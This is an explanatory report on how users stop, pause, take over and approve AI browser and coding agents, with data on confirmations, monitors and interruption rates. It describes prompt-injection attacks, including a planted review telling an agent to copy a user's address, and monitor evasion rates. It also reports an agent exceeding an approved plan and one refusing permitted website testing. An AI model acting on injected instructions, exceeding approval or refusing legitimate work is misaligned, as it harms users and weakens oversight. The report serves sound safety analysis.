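At Operator's launch, OpenAI said that in takeover mode the agent "does not collect or screenshot information entered by the user". According to the later help page for ChatGPT agent, the software captures no screenshots at all while the user controls the browser. The difference would matter to a user who opened a bank statement during a takeover, because the user would be viewing that information rather than entering it.

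OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) explains that the model doesn't need data such as passwords and that it is safer if the model never sees them.

These promises from OpenAI cover what it records and what the model sees. The user's typing still passes through OpenAI's machine, because the browser runs there. Users also cannot check from the screen whether OpenAI keeps these promises.

The agent starts taking screenshots again after the user hands back control. Websites usually replace a password with dots, but many show a card number in full until the user submits the form. If the user types the number and hands back control without submitting it, the next screenshot could include it. In ChatGPT agent, screenshots stayed in the conversation history until the user deleted the conversation, and OpenAI then had up to 90 days to remove them from its systems. A limited number of authorised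 staff and contractors could see them, for example when investigating abuse. Users therefore had good reason to move past the payment form, or clear it, before handing back control.

If the user has connected their email account to ChatGPT, the agent might also learn what happened from the florist's order confirmation, which would show the delivery date and perhaps the last digits of the card.

#### What a signed-in session gives the agent

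Hiding the password doesn't limit what the agent can do once the user has signed in. The florist's site recognises the browser by a cookie, and the same browser goes back to the agent. The agent can then read the order history and the saved addresses. If the user saved the card, the agent could use it to buy something else without ever seeing the number.

Cookies in ChatGPT agent lasted from one session to the next, as they do in an ordinary browser. If a user signed in to a site to order a bouquet, that login could still be active a week later when they gave the agent an unrelated task. The user could log out of all sites and delete the browsing data with one click in the settings.

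OpenAI named websites that users had signed in to through takeover as one source of new risk in ChatGPT agent. The concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, hoping the agent will follow them. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a product review for the agent to open the user's account page and copy their home address into a form.

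OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives test results for attacks of this kind, based on scenarios from red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system. When the agent had to fetch the sensitive data before it could leak it, the model resisted 67% of the attacks, compared with 75% for the version of Operator then in use. The tests covered the model alone, without the product's monitors and confirmations, and the attacks were designed to succeed, so ordinary browsing would produce far fewer failures. Still, a model that fails a third of such tests should stay signed in only to the accounts the task needs.

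### Confirmations, Watch Mode and the injection monitor

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, also describe three cases in which the agent stops and nobody else needs to touch the page. The figures below are for 2025 models. They come from the *Operator System Card* (2025), which covers the original version based on GPT-4o, from OpenAI's (2025) May update on moving Operator to o3, and from the July card for ChatGPT agent.

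| Halt | Who triggers it? | What resumes the task? | Measured performance of 2025 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | The user, or the model by asking | The user hands back control | No figure |
| Confirmation | The model, before an action with real consequences | The user's approval | The model asked in 92% of the cases that called for it (GPT-4o Operator), 94% (o3 Operator) and 91.0% (ChatGPT agent) |
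| Watch Mode | The software, when the user is inactive or leaves the page | The user comes back and resumes | No figure |
| Injection monitor | A separate model that checks the screen | Presumably the user, after reading a warning | It caught 99% of 77 attacks and flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens |

#### Confirmations

OpenAI tested Operator's model without safeguards on 100 typical tasks. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which the user could have reversed within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong person, a wrong item in a food order and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

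OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%, but it doesn't explain the calculation. The estimate seems to depend on users spotting the error when the agent asks them to confirm. If the agent asks "Shall I save this reminder?" without showing the date, many users will agree even when the date is wrong.

The 92% in the table comes from a test of 607 tasks in 20 categories. It measures how often the model asked when it should have, but not how often it asked unnecessarily. The second number would also be useful, because people who have to approve every trivial step may stop reading the questions.

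In the July card, OpenAI gives 90.8% for the GPT-4o version of Operator and 92.1% for the o3 version, but earlier documents gave 92% and 94% for the same models. The test or its scoring must have changed, so the percentages are not directly comparable across documents. OpenAI also considers ChatGPT agent's 91.0% an underestimate, because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. The differences between the three models are too small to mean much.

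Results were better for the most serious actions. ChatGPT agent asked first in every test case involving completing a financial transaction or editing permissions, and in 99.9% of those involving high-stakes messages. The o3 version of Operator also asked before every financial transaction in its test. So the agent would very probably ask before paying for the flowers, but it might well not ask before changing the delivery date, which costs nothing and looks like an ordinary click.

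These confirmations are weaker than the approval prompts in Codex, where the software holds a command until someone answers. OpenAI says it trained the model to produce the browser confirmations. If the model doesn't recognise a click as important, it produces no confirmation, and the software doesn't hold the click.

*ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents on MIT's website, describes an agent that can ask for feedback but in some cases continues if the user doesn't give any. The entry lists user input as a requirement for purchases.

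#### Watch Mode

In Watch Mode, Operator's software paused the agent on certain sensitive sites, such as email services, when the user became inactive or left the page. This didn't depend on the model's judgement about a particular click. The user could resume after coming back.

OpenAI extended the rule in ChatGPT agent. Once the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a signed-in email or bank account, Watch Mode stayed on for the rest of the task. If the agent opened the user's email to find the mother's address and then went to the florist, the user still had to watch it choose the flowers. This makes sense as a defence against prompt injection, because an instruction the agent read in an email could change what it did on another site.

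The software could detect whether the user was present, but not whether they were paying attention. Someone who occasionally moved the mouse while reading something else would probably have kept the agent running. OpenAI doesn't report how long a user had to be inactive before the agent paused, or how many errors people caught while watching.

#### The injection monitor

The monitor is a second model that checks the current screenshot and pauses the agent if it detects a possible hidden instruction. For the May 2025 version, OpenAI called it the primary layer of defence against prompt injection.

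The agent's own model could still be fooled. On 31 scenarios that had worked against earlier versions, the original Operator model fell for 23%, compared with 62% before OpenAI added any protection. The o3 version fell for 20%, or about one scenario fewer. OpenAI says that not every scenario was a real concern. When it reviewed the original model's failures by hand, it found only one that was worrying, and the monitor had caught it.

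The monitor missed one of its 77 test attacks, a borderline case that Operator itself did not fall for. But those attacks came from OpenAI's own red-teaming sessions, and after one session OpenAI raised the detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. This shows that OpenAI could respond quickly to a new attack, but it also suggests that the detection rate for attacks nobody had tried yet might have been closer to 79%.

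OpenAI reports that 90% of its monitor's alarms in a test were correct. That share would be lower in ordinary use, where attacks are rare. The monitor flagged about one harmless screen in 300. At that rate, if one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, the monitor would raise roughly 33 false alarms for every real one.

False alarms also add up over a long task. If they were spread evenly, an order that took 50 screens would have about a 15% chance of at least one unnecessary pause. That is tolerable for a user who is watching, but a nuisance for one who has left the agent to work alone. Users will also learn that the warnings are usually wrong, so they may not read a real one carefully.

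Operator also refused some tasks outright, such as bank transfers. A refusal isn't a pause, since the agent has no task to resume.

### From Operator to ChatGPT Work

The controls changed little in Operator's short life. In May 2025, OpenAI replaced the model and kept the same layers of protection around it.

In July 2025, ChatGPT agent added more ways to intervene. Besides taking over, the user could interrupt to clarify or change the task, pause it, ask for a progress summary, or stop it and receive partial results. OpenAI's "interrupt" was closer to steering as defined above, because the agent then used the new information to continue from where it had stopped.

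The agent also had more tools than Operator, including a text-only browser and a terminal on the same virtual computer. OpenAI describes takeover as control of the browser and doesn't say whether a terminal command would also stop if the user took over during a task.

#### The month without takeover

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. The agent's web browser, called the cloud browser, runs on a remote computer as Operator's did, but at first it had much less access. The July edition of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* states that it worked only on public pages and could not sign in to websites or complete payments. If a site required either step, the task stopped.

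The flower order would therefore have ended at the payment page, the point at which Operator would have asked the user to take over. ChatGPT could return the page for review, but the user had to finish the purchase in their own browser. This is inconvenient but clear, because the agent never gets a signed-in session and nobody has to wonder what it will do after a hand-back.

The restriction lasted less than seven weeks. On 25 August, OpenAI let the cloud browser work on some sites that require a login. Notebookcheck pointed out that OpenAI's documentation had ruled this out shortly before.

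#### A sign-in form in place of a takeover

OpenAI now lets users log in to some sites without taking over the browser. An edition of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* from after the August change describes a secure form that appears when the agent reaches a supported sign-in page. The agent pauses, the user enters a username and password in the form, and the software sends them directly to the remote browser. The model doesn't receive them, and OpenAI states that ChatGPT doesn't store them.

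Before the form appears, a separate model checks the request and the destination for signs of phishing, in which a fake page collects passwords. The user can also check the address and look at the live site. In an ordinary takeover, the user has to notice a fake page without the model's help.

The form also prevents changes the agent doesn't know about. The user can't change the delivery date through a form that only takes a username and password, so the agent can safely assume that nothing happened except a sign-in. The session still lasts until it expires or the user clears the site's data, so a signed-in browser carries the same risks as before.

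#### What takeover, pause and stop do now

Full takeover is still available. If ChatGPT gets stuck, it asks the user to take over on a phone or computer. The user can also ask in the chat for control, and ChatGPT replies with a link to the browser.

Taking control through a link in a reply is slower than using a menu item, because the user has to message the model and wait for it to send the link. OpenAI doesn't say whether the agent keeps working during that wait, so a user who sees it about to order the wrong flowers is better off stopping the task than asking for the browser.

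OpenAI recommends stopping the task if the agent opens the wrong site or uses incorrect information. The help page doesn't specify what happens to a click in progress or whether the user can resume a stopped task. It describes the agent pausing when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. It doesn't describe a way for the user to pause the agent, although ChatGPT agent had one.

By default, the agent asks before it visits a new website. The user can instead let ChatGPT approve sites that look safe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Even on an allowed site, ChatGPT is supposed to ask in the chat before it makes a payment or confirms a booking.

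The current page doesn't mention Watch Mode. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it might revisit the rule, which fits poorly with the new product because Watch Mode paused the agent when the user left, while the cloud browser is meant to keep working after the user has closed the computer. OpenAI may still require supervision in some cases that the page doesn't list. But in the system the page describes, the user's safeguard is answering the agent's questions rather than watching it, so protection depends more than before on the agent asking the right questions.

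The current documentation also omits the 2025 promise about screenshots. OpenAI states that the model can't see a username or password entered in the sign-in form, but it makes no such statement about a manual takeover. This omission affects card payments, which will probably require a takeover because OpenAI tells users not to paste card details into the conversation and the sign-in form is for credentials. The old promise may still apply, but the current documentation gives no basis for relying on it.

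OpenAI has since added another automatic halt with its GPT-6 Astra model, released to a limited set of organisations from 3 September 2026. A monitor, separate from the injection monitor, looks for signs that the agent may have misinterpreted its instructions. ChatGPT may then pause or stop the conversation so that the user can decide what to do. OpenAI gives no detection rate in the announcement.

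At the end of September, OpenAI went further towards unattended work with "dots", agents that have their own cloud computer and keep working between conversations. The user sets in advance what a dot may do on its own.

#### Takeover in practice

A takeover can also fail for technical reasons. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, a reviewer tried the browser the day after it gained sign-in. On an iPhone, the reviewer took over to solve a CAPTCHA on Apple's affiliate site and succeeded after several attempts, and the agent then collected the data. At other times the agent asked the reviewer to take over, but the reviewer couldn't because the interface froze or the login panel didn't appear. The feature didn't work at all in Safari on a Mac, although the Mac could use the iPhone's sessions once the reviewer had signed in on the phone.

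The agent may also refuse to continue after the user hands back control. In the OpenAI forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, a user complains that ChatGPT Work refused to test a website even after the user had signed in manually through the cloud browser. The old ChatGPT agent had done the same job. When asked, the model cited a restriction in its browser environment. This is one anonymous report, and a model's explanation of its own limits is not very reliable.

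### A card number and a changed delivery date

Suppose the agent has filled the basket, selected Friday delivery and asked the user to take over to enter the card details. While doing so, the user remembers that their mother is away on Friday. The user changes the delivery to Saturday, which costs five dollars more, and looks briefly at a larger bouquet but decides against it. They then continue to the order summary page and hand back control without placing the order.

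If the software took no screenshots during the takeover and kept no list of the user's actions, the agent has to rely on the summary page.

| During the takeover | What the agent can see afterwards | What it can't know |
|---|---|---|
| The user entered a card | That the page now has a payment method, perhaps with the last four digits | The full number, unless the page still shows it |
| The user changed Friday to Saturday | The new date, if it is on the visible part of the page | Who changed it, and whether it was deliberate |
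| The total rose by five dollars | The new total | The reason, unless the page lists a delivery charge |
| The user looked at a larger bouquet | Nothing | That the user considered it |

If the date is visible, the agent can see that the page shows Saturday, although its instruction was for Friday. The screenshot doesn't show whether the user changed the date, the florist ran out of Friday deliveries, or the agent clicked the wrong day earlier. An agent that follows the original instruction too strictly could change the date back to Friday, and the flowers would arrive when nobody is home. A better agent would mention the difference and ask which day the user wants.

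If the date is further down the page, the agent will probably keep using Friday as the delivery date. This may do less harm to the order, because the florist's site has the right date and the flowers still arrive on Saturday. But the agent may then wrongly report a Friday delivery, or put one in the user's calendar.

The confirmation before payment gives the user another chance to catch the problem if it includes the delivery date. Most people would notice the error if the agent asked, "Shall I place the order for $54, with delivery on Friday?" But a user who has just fixed the date by hand has little reason to check it again, so most would miss the error if the agent only asked, "Shall I place the order?"

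The risk is greater if the user also pressed "Place order" during the takeover. A confirmation page would show the agent that the purchase was complete. But if the user then returned to the florist's home page, the agent would see an empty basket, and might assume the task was unfinished and start filling the basket again. It should still ask before paying, but the user would need to recognise that it was asking about a second order.

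The user can avoid all this by sending a message when handing back control, such as "I entered the card and moved delivery to Saturday on purpose. I haven't placed the order yet." The agent then doesn't need to infer any of it from the page, and the message contains nothing the user wanted to keep private.

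## Controls when the agent works in the user's own browser

An agent can also work in the browser on the user's own computer, either as an extension or as part of the browser. The user's clicks and keystrokes then reach the page without passing through the provider's software. For example, while the agent fills in a florist's order form, the user can change the delivery date without pressing a takeover button, and the agent's software may not detect the change.

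The agent usually gets the user's logins too. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes an extension that reads, types and clicks "using your existing logins". Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, a security analysis of the beta from December 2025, criticises the lack of a setting to turn this off. OpenAI's Atlas browser had a logged-out mode, in which the agent worked without the user's existing cookies, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*.

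The user has often signed in already, so the agent may not need to stop at a login page and ask them to take over. This avoids an interruption, but it also removes a prompt that would have brought the user back to the screen.

It can be hard to work out later whether the user or the agent took an action. Zenity Labs points out that a website can't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

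### How an extension controls a page

According to Zenity Labs, Claude's extension has a background program that runs the agent, scripts inside each web page that read the page and can act on it, and a side panel that shows the conversation. The extension reaches Anthropic's model over the internet and carries out actions on the user's computer. When Gemini's agent in Chrome launched, 9to5Google (2026) reported that it divides the work similarly.

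Claude's extension needs Chrome's debugging connection for most of its actions. This connection lets a program inspect and operate a tab, and web developers normally use it to find faults in their pages. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* (September 2026) says the `debugger` permission lets Claude click buttons, type text and take screenshots.

The extension depends on this connection, as a post on the feedback forum of Orion, another browser, shows. The user ismi installed the extension, but clicking its icon did nothing. Another member traced the fault to the extension's background program, which failed because Orion lacks Chrome's debugging interface.

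Google's help page doesn't describe how Gemini sends clicks to a page. Gemini is part of Chrome, so it may not need this connection.

### Cancelling the debugging connection

Chrome warns the user when an extension opens a debugging connection. UiPath's *Debugging banner notification after extension upgrade to Manifest V3* (2024), a help page for a different automation extension, describes a banner with a Cancel button and a message that the extension has "started debugging this browser". Claude's extension uses the same type of connection, so its users presumably see a similar banner and may assume that Cancel stops the agent.

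Anthropic doesn't document what clicking Cancel on the banner does to Claude, and its *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting*, from November 2026, doesn't mention the banner. UiPath tells users they can safely click Cancel, but its extension uses the connection to load a selection screen, so that advice doesn't apply to an agent in the middle of a task.

If Cancel closes the connection, Claude should lose the ability to click, type and take screenshots through it. The turn might still continue, because the model could receive an error and try another tool, or the extension could reconnect. OpenSkillIndex's *Claude-skill-registry claude-chrome-debugging*, a user-written troubleshooting guide, describes a conflict over the debugging connection in which clicks and screenshots fail but Claude can still open pages and fill in forms. The guide is weak evidence of what Cancel does, but if cancelling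 has the same effect, the agent could still change the address on the order.

A user can test this by giving Claude a harmless task, such as opening ten encyclopedia articles one after another, and clicking Cancel during the third. Until the result is clear, it is safer not to rely on the banner to stop Claude.

### Stop and takeover in Gemini

Google has the clearest documentation of the four products compared here. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* (July 2026 copy), the user can stop a task by clicking Stop in the Gemini chat or closing the tab Gemini is using. The tab also has a "Take over task" button. To hand the task back, the user returns to the chat and clicks "Resume" or "Give back task".

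"Take over task" therefore also works as a pause. A user who isn't sure about the bouquet can press it, look at the page for five minutes without touching anything, and then resume the same task. The coding agents lack this kind of pause. Google doesn't describe what happens to a click that Gemini has already started.

Gemini also prompts the user to take over for certain steps, including completing a payment, accepting terms of service and creating an account. It prompts for confirmation before others, such as submitting a form or sending a message. 9to5Google reported in January that the user had to press the buy button. But Google lists completing a purchase without permission among the mistakes Gemini can make, so the user can't rely on being prompted.

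Gemini continues its task while the user visits other sites. An icon marks Gemini's tab, and a notification appears when Gemini needs something from the user. Google advises that monitoring tasks is the most important protection, but a user who is reading in another tab isn't monitoring the task.

Google doesn't say whether the task also stops if the user closes the side panel, or whether clicking on the page without first pressing "Take over task" halts the agent. It also doesn't say what information Gemini receives about the steps a user does by hand. Chrome's browsing history shows an icon next to the sites Gemini visited, which gives the user a partial record afterwards.

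### Approvals in Claude in Chrome

Anthropic's guides to Claude in Chrome explain in detail how to approve actions, but not how to stop the agent. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* tells users to "stop the task immediately" if Claude starts visiting unexpected websites or asking for sensitive information. The side panel almost certainly has a control for this, but the get-started guide, permissions guide and troubleshooting page don't describe a button for stopping the agent or taking control.

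Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, from August 2026, lists three modes:

- In "Manually approve", Claude asks before each action, and the user can allow or deny it.
- In "Automatically approve", a classifier reviews the actions, as in Claude Code's auto mode. If it blocks one, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. After repeated blocks, it goes back to asking about every step.
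- In "Skip all approvals", nothing checks the actions automatically, and Claude doesn't pause to ask.

The newer side panel, which runs as a session of Claude Cowork (Anthropic's agent for longer tasks), starts in the automatic mode, so a user who wants to approve each action should switch to manual approval before giving Claude the task. Anthropic doesn't say whether switching mid-task applies to the next action.

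The older side panel instead asks the user to approve a whole plan. Zenity Labs found that the beta version could go beyond an approved plan. After Zenity approved a plan to summarise a page, Claude also opened Wikipedia.

Anthropic's descriptions conflict on purchases. The permissions guide says Claude may not make purchases in any mode, but *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, also from August, says Claude asks before making one. Claude could therefore either refuse or ask for approval at the florist's payment page.

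When Claude Code uses the extension and reaches a login page or CAPTCHA, it pauses and asks the user to handle it, according to Anthropic. This requires no formal takeover, because the page is already open in the user's own browser and the user can start typing.

Claude keeps working when the user switches to another tab, as long as Chrome stays open. Anthropic doesn't say what closing the side panel or one of Claude's tabs does to the task. Closing the panel may have little effect, because the newer sessions run in the cloud and the user can continue them on another device. Quitting Chrome should stop Claude from clicking in that browser, but a session with access to the user's email through a separate connector might still be able to use the email.

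Open tabs also don't show whether Claude is still working. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps its tabs in a group. If the group contains real pages when the user exits, Claude Code leaves it open so that the user can keep reading them. The `/clear` command normally closes the whole group.

### Atlas and Comet

OpenAI has withdrawn Atlas. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* scheduled the browser to stop working on 9 August 2026 and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. Those are different products, so their controls can't be inferred from the ones in Atlas.

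Atlas showed "Take control" and "Stop" buttons at the bottom of the page while its agent worked, as seen in a screenshot on developer Simon Willison's blog. Willison also quoted OpenAI's help page, where the company promised that the user could pause, interrupt or take over at any time. By June 2026, OpenAI's page on agent mode no longer named either button, but it described a halt like Operator's Watch Mode on certain sensitive sites, such as those of banks.

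Comet is a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. According to the AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry, the user can pause or stop the agent at any time but has hardly any opportunity to take over or give feedback while it works. The browser window is tinted while the agent is active, and a sidebar lists its actions.

An update made Perplexity's Comet ask for permission before acting in the browser and let it work across several tabs, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity upgrades Comet to multitask across your tabs*. The Technology Express' *Perplexity Upgrades Comet Assistant With Stronger AI Safeguards* mentions controls for stopping the assistant or giving it more guidance, but doesn't explain when the guidance takes effect. Company account administrators can remove the "Always Allow" option, which lets Comet act without confirmation, according to a copy of a Perplexity help page.

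| | Gemini in Chrome, July 2026 | Claude in Chrome, August to November 2026 | Atlas, withdrawn | Comet, as recorded in the Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | "Stop" in the chat | No button described | "Stop" on the page | Yes, at any time |
| Pause | "Take over task", then "Resume" | No button described; approval prompts hold single actions | OpenAI promised one | Yes, at any time |
| Take control | "Take over task" | No button described | "Take control" | Hardly any opportunity |
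| Do the user's own clicks halt the agent? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not recorded |
| What does closing the agent's tab do? | It stops the task | Not stated | Not stated | Not recorded |
| What does closing the side panel do? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not recorded |
| Does work continue while the user is in another tab? | Yes | Yes, while Chrome is open | Not stated | Not recorded |

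### What the 2025 AI Agent Index recorded

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued a broader set of 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. For each agent, they filled in 45 fields from public information, including one on emergency stops. They inspected interfaces through accounts and demos where they could, but ran no experiments. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Under a quarter responded, and only four sent substantive comments.

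The Index rates autonomy from level 1 to level 5 by the user's role. At level 1, the user directs the work and makes the decisions; at level 4, the user mainly approves actions; and at level 5, the user only observes. Staufer and colleagues place browser agents at levels 4 and 5, and chat assistants at levels 1 to 3.

The AI Agent Index lists a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents it covers. Four others had none, although they worked autonomously: Alibaba's Mobile-Agent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. The paper doesn't place the remaining six in either group. It also gives no separate count for browser agents, but the Index's website classifies Mobile-Agent as one, so at least one of the five browser agents lacked a documented way to pause or stop it.

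Staufer and colleagues also report that two of the five browser agents, Comet and Browser Use, gave users no means of involvement once a task had begun. This seems to conflict with the Comet entry, according to which the user can pause or stop at any time. They may have meant that users could end the task but not redirect it, which this report would call an interrupt without steering. The figure of two in five is also uncertain because the website classes Browser Use as an enterprise agent.

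The Index covers the browser controls of only two of the four products compared above, Comet and Atlas. Google launched auto browse in January 2026, after the Index's cutoff, and Claude in Chrome has no entry of its own. The Index is better evidence of how little companies had published by the end of 2025 than of how stop buttons work now.

### A click aimed at an old screenshot

Sharing a tab creates a problem that a stop button doesn't solve. Suppose the agent is ordering flowers and the user wants to check their mother's house number:

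1. The software takes a screenshot of the bouquet page. The "Add to basket" button is 840 pixels from the left and 610 from the top.
2. The software sends the screenshot to the model, which needs four seconds to respond.
3. Two seconds later, the user opens the florist's address book in the same tab.
4. The model responds with a request to click at 840, 610.
5. The software clicks there. In the address book, that point is on the "Delete" button next to the mother's address.

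The model and the user both made reasonable choices. The model picked the right button for the page it received, and the user only wanted to look something up.

The usual safeguards are unlikely to catch this. Anthropic's permissions guide forbids Claude to make permanent deletions, but the model's command was to click "Add to basket". For the same reason, a confirmation that depends on the model recognising a serious action wouldn't appear. The only protection might be an "Are you sure?" message on the florist's site.

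The next screenshot shows an address book with an address missing. Unless the software records the user's navigation, the model's history contains its click followed by this unexpected page, so the model may process the page as the result of its click. It would then probably go back and try again, and the user might not notice the deletion until they needed the address.

Scrolling by a few lines can cause this too, by putting another button under the same point. Typing can also go wrong, because text usually goes into whichever field is active. If the user clicks into the search box while the agent is writing the card message, the rest may end up in the search box.

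Switching to a different tab is much safer. Claude and Gemini can keep working in their own tabs while the user is elsewhere, so their clicks don't go to whatever is on the screen. An agent that operates the whole desktop with the user's mouse pointer doesn't have this separation.

How the agent identifies a button also affects what happens if the user changes the page before the agent clicks. Zenity Labs explains that most agentic browsers use a structured list of the page's elements, in which each button has an identifier, and that Claude can use such a list or a screenshot. If the model asks to click an element from the list after the user has moved to another page, the software should find that the element no longer exists and return an error. But if the user swaps the roses for lilies on the same page, "Add to basket" may still be the same button, and the agent would then order the wrong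 flowers.

### Locking input, checking again and halting

The software could ignore the user's mouse and keyboard in the agent's tab until the user presses a takeover button. This lock would bring back the rule of one operator at a time. The stop button would still have to work during the lock, and users might resent being shut out of a page in their own browser. The lock also wouldn't prevent the site itself from changing the page, such as when a banner loads late and pushes down a button the agent is about to click.

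Checking the page again just before each click covers more cases. The software could compare the page's address and the element under the click with those in the screenshot, and cancel the click if they differ. It should do this on the user's computer, where it takes very little time, because the page could change again while the model was responding to a new screenshot. The hard part is distinguishing changes that should stop the click, such as a new price, from those that shouldn't, such as a new advertisement.

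Pausing on user input is the simplest rule for the user to understand. Any click, scroll or key press in the agent's tab would pause the task until the user chose to resume. The agent's software would have to keep track of its own clicks to avoid pausing itself, and an accidental scroll would interrupt a long task. A click the software had already sent could still take effect after the pause.

| Defence | The user opens another page in the agent's tab | The site moves the button by itself | Main cost |
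|---|---|---|---|
| Locking input | Prevents it | No protection | The user has to unlock the page to fix anything |
| Checking again before acting | Cancels the click | Cancels the click | Harmless changes may also cancel clicks |
| Halting on user input | Pauses the agent before the click, unless it is already on its way | No protection | Accidental input stops the work |

Checking again and halting would work well together, since halting also keeps the agent from undoing what the user has just changed. The help pages for Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome and Atlas don't document any of these three defences, and the Index doesn't record one for Comet, though the products may still have one. For example, Gemini's "Take over task" button would be consistent with a lock, but Google doesn't say that the tab ignores the user's clicks until they press the button.

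In the automatic mode, Anthropic's classifier compares each action with the user's original request and blocks it if the two don't match. This is a defence against prompt injection. Anthropic reports that with the classifier and a separate scan of web content, none of the test attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5, compared with 3.8% without them. But Anthropic doesn't describe the classifier as checking whether the screenshot is still current. Adding a bouquet to the basket matches the request, so the classifier could approve the click even though the page has changed.

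Manual approval could make an outdated click more likely, because the action waits while the user reads the prompt, which may take half a minute instead of four seconds. A careful user may scroll to see what Claude is about to click, which would move the button on the screen before they press Allow. The software would need to check the page after the approval.

Until the makers document such a check, the user can look up the address in a new tab and leave the agent's tab alone. With Gemini, a user who needs to change something on the agent's page should press "Take over task" first. With Claude, they should stop the task, make the change, and mention it when asking Claude to continue.

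## How often people step in and how agents respond

Interrupt controls help only if people use them and the model acts on any corrections it gets. Usage logs give some evidence of how often people step in, and experiments in which researchers deliberately interrupt agents give some evidence of how models respond.

### What Anthropic counted in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, some in Claude Code and some from customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the sessions, so they had Claude classify them. In this study, a turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

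The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell back somewhat.

Users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. Experienced users also made more use of full auto-approval, which lets Claude run without any manual approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

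Claude also classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption doesn't always mean that someone caught a mistake, since some users had received enough help (7%) or wanted to do the next step themselves (7%).

Claude can also stop by itself to ask a question. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, Claude offered a choice between approaches, while in only 11% it sought approval or confirmation before an action. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments.

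*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) found fewer questions from Claude than Anthropic did. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, but Claude asked for clarification in only 3.0% to 3.2%. Part of the gap with Anthropic's results may come from how questions were counted. The paper's example of a clarification request is a call to a dedicated question tool, so the count may miss questions that Claude asked in ordinary text. The two studies also cover different users, and the *SWE-chat* logs run to September 2026.

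### Does watching replace approving?

Anthropic attributes the two trends to a change of strategy as users gain experience. New users check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that the rise in interruptions indicates "some form of active monitoring", and advises policymakers not to require approval of every action.

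The change of strategy is plausible. A developer who can refuse a migration at a prompt has no reason to press Esc, but without the prompt they have to interrupt the agent to object. So the interrupt rate could rise even if people were supervising less. Suppose that in every hundred turns, a new user refuses six commands and interrupts five times, while an experienced user with auto-approval refuses none and interrupts nine times. Interruptions have nearly doubled, but total objections have fallen from eleven to nine.

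Those refusal figures are invented, because Anthropic's article doesn't give any. It also doesn't give the interrupt rate for auto-approved sessions alone, so some of the extra interruptions might come from sessions where the user was still approving actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same results less favourably, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The increase was four turns in a hundred, which fits both descriptions.

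The experienced users are also an unusual group. The comparison, which Anthropic published on 18 February, covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who tried Claude Code and gave up are counted only in the figures for beginners. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that the default settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each action.

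Inside Anthropic, by contrast, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this fall as good news too. Both interpretations may be right, since this figure tracks a workforce over time and the other compares users by experience. But the number of interventions alone can't measure oversight.

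Monitoring an agent can replace approving its actions only if the user is watching, notices the mistake, and stops the agent before it causes harm.

None of these studies recorded whether anyone was looking at the screen. People can easily watch a 45-second turn, but few will follow every command in one that lasts 45 minutes. In a later study, Anthropic put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, which is a long time to watch a terminal. Among customers' own agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

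Some agent mistakes leave users more time to step in than others. In one example from Baumann and colleagues, a user asked for a change to a README file, a project's introductory document, but the agent started running installation commands. The user noticed, interrupted, and repeated the request word for word. But a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone has read it. A twenty-minute database migration leaves more time, though it may change its first thousand rows within seconds.

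Users make most corrections after the agent stops, not while it is working. Across their dataset, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 4.5% of turns but objected to the agent's work after 45.7%, about ten times as often. Users seem to review finished work more than they watch it happen. Reviewing works well for unreleased code, but it comes too late for a payment or a deleted table.

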